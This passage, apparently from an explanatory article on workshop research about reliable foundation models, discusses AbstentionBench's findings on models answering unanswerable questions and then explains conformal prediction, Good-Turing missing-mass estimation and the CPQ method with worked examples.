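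The test procedure may also have contributed. After s1.1 finished reasoning or ran out of tokens, the procedure added the words "Final Answer:" to make it respond. The ordinary models had no such cue, and "I don't know" is an odd way to complete it. The comparison is worth repeating with more neutral wording.

### Inability or habit?

The paper also tests a simple remedy using a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. This prompt tells the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question is unclear or rests on a wrong assumption. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision.

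This is the paper's most immediately useful result for developers. But Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt a patch, and argue that instructions cannot fix a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". The prompt hints at what to look for by describing several of the situations that the benchmark tests, but real users will also ask kinds of bad questions that no developer listed in advance.

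But the prompt's success is also evidence against the claim of inability. If a one-sentence instruction makes a model abstain on a question it would otherwise have answered, at least part of the problem is a tendency to answer. The ladder example also suggests this, since s1.1 had already identified the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a follow-up from August 2025, confirms that reasoning models are weak at abstaining, but presents evidence that they internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems and then fail to act on the difference. It also proposes a method for improving their abstention.

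If models recognise that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway, developers could improve them considerably by changing what training rewards, for instance by including unsolvable problems in reasoning training and giving credit for identifying the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend adding uncertain cases to this training. Models that could not recognise such questions would need new abilities. The evidence so far suggests that models recognise when a problem is missing a number but answer anyway. It is less clear whether they recognise false premises, because a model may not know that the premise is false.

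### Publication and later use

Kirichenko and colleagues later published the work in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2025, with the same main figures. They had also released their code, including a smaller version of the benchmark that runs in under five minutes on one graphics processor. The small version is good enough for a rough check, but for Llama 3.1 8B it gave a recall of 74% on stale questions, compared with 95% on the full set.

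All of the questions are in English. They are also public, so developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores could rise without models getting better at handling new questions. The authors suggest keeping a private set of questions to guard against this.

The models are also from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page has results for 23 models, with average scores from 0.486 to 0.813. The lab lists the models only by code and combines precision, recall and F1 in its averages, so these results can't show whether newer models abstain more reliably. Repeating the paired comparison would be most useful, with reasoning models that learned from different teachers and a judge whose assessments of those models' answers have been checked by people.

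## Accepted papers on causes, remedies and guarantees

The organisers of R2-FM invited papers on why models fail, how to improve them and what researchers can prove about them, but the incomplete public record doesn't show which papers on these topics they accepted, or whether any was selected for a talk. *AbstentionBench*, the only paper confirmed as accepted, mainly measures a failure. The most likely place to find a full list is OpenReview, where authors submitted their papers.

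The workshop probably accepted papers on remedies, since its call for papers asked for work on changes to pre-training and post-training, and on ways to make models more reliable when they compute for longer before answering.

On guarantees, ICML lists the question of whether theory can make foundation models provably reliable and responsible. *Conformal Prediciton [sic] Beyond the Seen*, whose abstract is on ICML's site, is a good example of what an answer might look like, though its acceptance by R2-FM is unconfirmed. The paper deals with a language model that can give any answer and whose inner workings are hidden from the user.

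### How conformal prediction works

The paper builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The user chooses the coverage, which is how often the set should contain the correct answer, for example 80% of the time.

The standard version needs some questions with known answers, called calibration questions. For each one, researchers calculate a score that is high when the correct answer looked unlikely to the model. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With *n* calibration questions and a permitted error rate of *α*, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

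$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. That score becomes the cut-off. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions and the target is 80%, so *α* is 0.2 and *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The sorted scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The eighth is 0.70, so the set includes every answer that the model gives at least a 30% probability.

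| New question | Probabilities of the four options | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Model is fairly sure | A 85%, B 10%, C 3%, D 2% | A |
| Model is torn | A 45%, B 35%, C 15%, D 5% | A, B |

The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the other nine. The score of its correct answer is then equally likely to fall at any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It falls in the first eight places 80% of the time, and in those cases the correct answer is in the set. Ties can only raise the coverage. The proof doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, so a bad model still reaches 80% coverage, but its sets will be larger.

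This makes the guarantee stronger than a low expected calibration error, which describes how a model did on past questions. A set containing every option would satisfy the guarantee but be useless, so researchers compare conformal methods by how informative their sets are at the same coverage.

### Answers the model never gave

The standard method works well for multiple-choice questions, where a program can score every option, but open-ended questions have no list of options to score. Many companies also let outsiders send questions to a model without showing them its internal probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* addresses this "query-only" setting, in which the only way to learn about the model is to ask it the same question several times and collect the replies.

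This limits coverage. If ten replies include the correct answer for 75% of questions, no method that chooses among those replies can reach 90% coverage. More queries may raise the limit, but each one takes time and money.

The other way to get past the ceiling is to let a set include "something else", which stands for every answer the model hasn't given. In this example, at least 15% of the sets would have to include it. The real share would be higher, because the method can't identify exactly which questions are missing their correct answer. Including it also makes a set less helpful, so the user has to balance coverage, the number of queries and how informative the sets are.

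The paper's method, Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ), is meant to find the best balance. One part determines how to use the queries, and another turns the replies into a set. The paper connects both to the missing mass problem, an old problem in statistics.

### Estimating what is missing

The missing mass is the total probability of all answers that have not yet appeared. Estimating it is the same problem as estimating the chance that the next butterfly a biologist catches will belong to a new species.

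The classic estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking during the Second World War. It is the number of answers that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of replies:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{\text{answers seen exactly once}}{\text{replies}}$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the year of a treaty. It answers 1848 six times, 1846 twice, and 1847 and 1851 once each. Two of the years appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer will be a year it hasn't given yet is 2/10, or 20%.

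This works because each reply can be removed in turn and compared with the other nine. Its answer is new only if it appears once in the full list, which is true of two of the ten replies. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass after nine replies, but the difference is usually small.

Ten replies still give only a rough estimate. A model that gives an answer other than its usual one 10% of the time will produce ten identical replies about 35% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. The estimate will be too high if a program treats "1848" and "in the year 1848" as different answers, because it will count too many answers as appearing only once. In the treaty example, six different wordings of 1848 would raise the estimate from 20% to 80%. Any method of this kind needs a reliable way to tell when two replies mean the same thing, which is much harder for a paragraph than for a date.

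### Where to spend the queries

The missing mass also helps to decide which questions deserve another query. If the model gives answer *y* with probability *p_y*, the average missing mass after *k* replies is

$$E[M_k] = \sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^k$$

because each answer contributes its own probability multiplied by the chance that it hasn't appeared. The benefit of one more query is the expected fall in this figure:

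$$E[M_k] - E[M_{k+1}] = \sum_y p_y^2(1-p_y)^k$$

The table shows how many percentage points each query takes off the missing mass for three questions. For the first question, the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. For the second, its answer is equally likely to be any of five, and for the third, any of a hundred.

| Question | First query | Second | Third | Fourth |
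|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant answer | 82 | 9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Five equal answers | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| A hundred equal answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With six queries in total, using two for each question would leave an average missing mass of 57%. The best plan is to use two on the first question, four on the second and none on the third, which lowers the average to 50%. The model is least sure about the third question, but a few more replies would hardly help, so it is better to accept that that question's set will need "something else".

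This example assumes that the probabilities are known. A real system has to estimate them from the replies, so it must make some queries on a question before it can tell whether more are worthwhile. The method also has to use the same policy on calibration questions and new ones, or the ranking argument behind the guarantee no longer holds.

### From replies to a guaranteed set

The missing mass can be low even when the correct answer hasn't appeared. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, its estimated missing mass is zero. The estimate only measures how the model tends to answer, so a guarantee about correct answers still requires calibration questions.

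A simpler method than CPQ shows how the two fit together. It puts every reply in the set and adds "something else" when the estimated missing mass reaches a threshold set by calibration. Each calibration question scores 0 if the correct answer is among the replies, and 1 minus its estimated missing mass if it isn't.

This example again uses nine calibration questions and a target of 80%. For six questions, the replies include the correct answer, so the score is 0. The other three have estimated missing masses of 70%, 50% and 10%, so they score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The eighth-lowest score is 0.5, so the method adds "something else" whenever the estimated missing mass is at least 50%. The treaty question's estimated missing mass is 20%, so it would get a list of four dates without "something else".

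This rule covers eight of the nine calibration questions. It misses the one with an estimate of 10%, where the model was consistent but wrong. The guarantee allows for such errors but can't be used to identify them. They are the errors most likely to mislead a user who takes consistency as a sign of knowledge.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* tested CPQ with two language models on three real-world tasks with open-ended answers. It also tested the query policy and the construction of the sets separately to see what each contributed. CPQ's sets were significantly more informative than those of existing conformal methods for language, but two models and three tasks are limited evidence that the same improvement would occur elsewhere. The coverage guarantee depends less on these results because it comes from a proof.

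### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof behind standard conformal prediction assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. If a hospital calibrates a system on common illnesses and then uses it in a clinic for rare ones, the stated coverage may be wrong. Yang and colleagues include this problem, called distribution shift, in their definition of reliability, and users most need a guarantee when it occurs.

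Like expected calibration error, coverage is an average, so it can hide differences between groups. Researchers can calibrate each group separately, but they have to decide in advance which groups matter and have enough labelled questions from each.

Conformal prediction also assumes that each question has a correct answer for the set to contain. Many of the questions Kirichenko and colleagues used have none. If a dog owner asks for a dose without giving the dog's weight, a set of three possible doses is no safer than a single dose, and "something else" doesn't show the owner what is missing. A developer could add such questions to the calibration data and treat a request for the missing information as the correct answer. The guarantee would then cover them too, but only if the calibration data had about the same mix of incomplete questions as real use.
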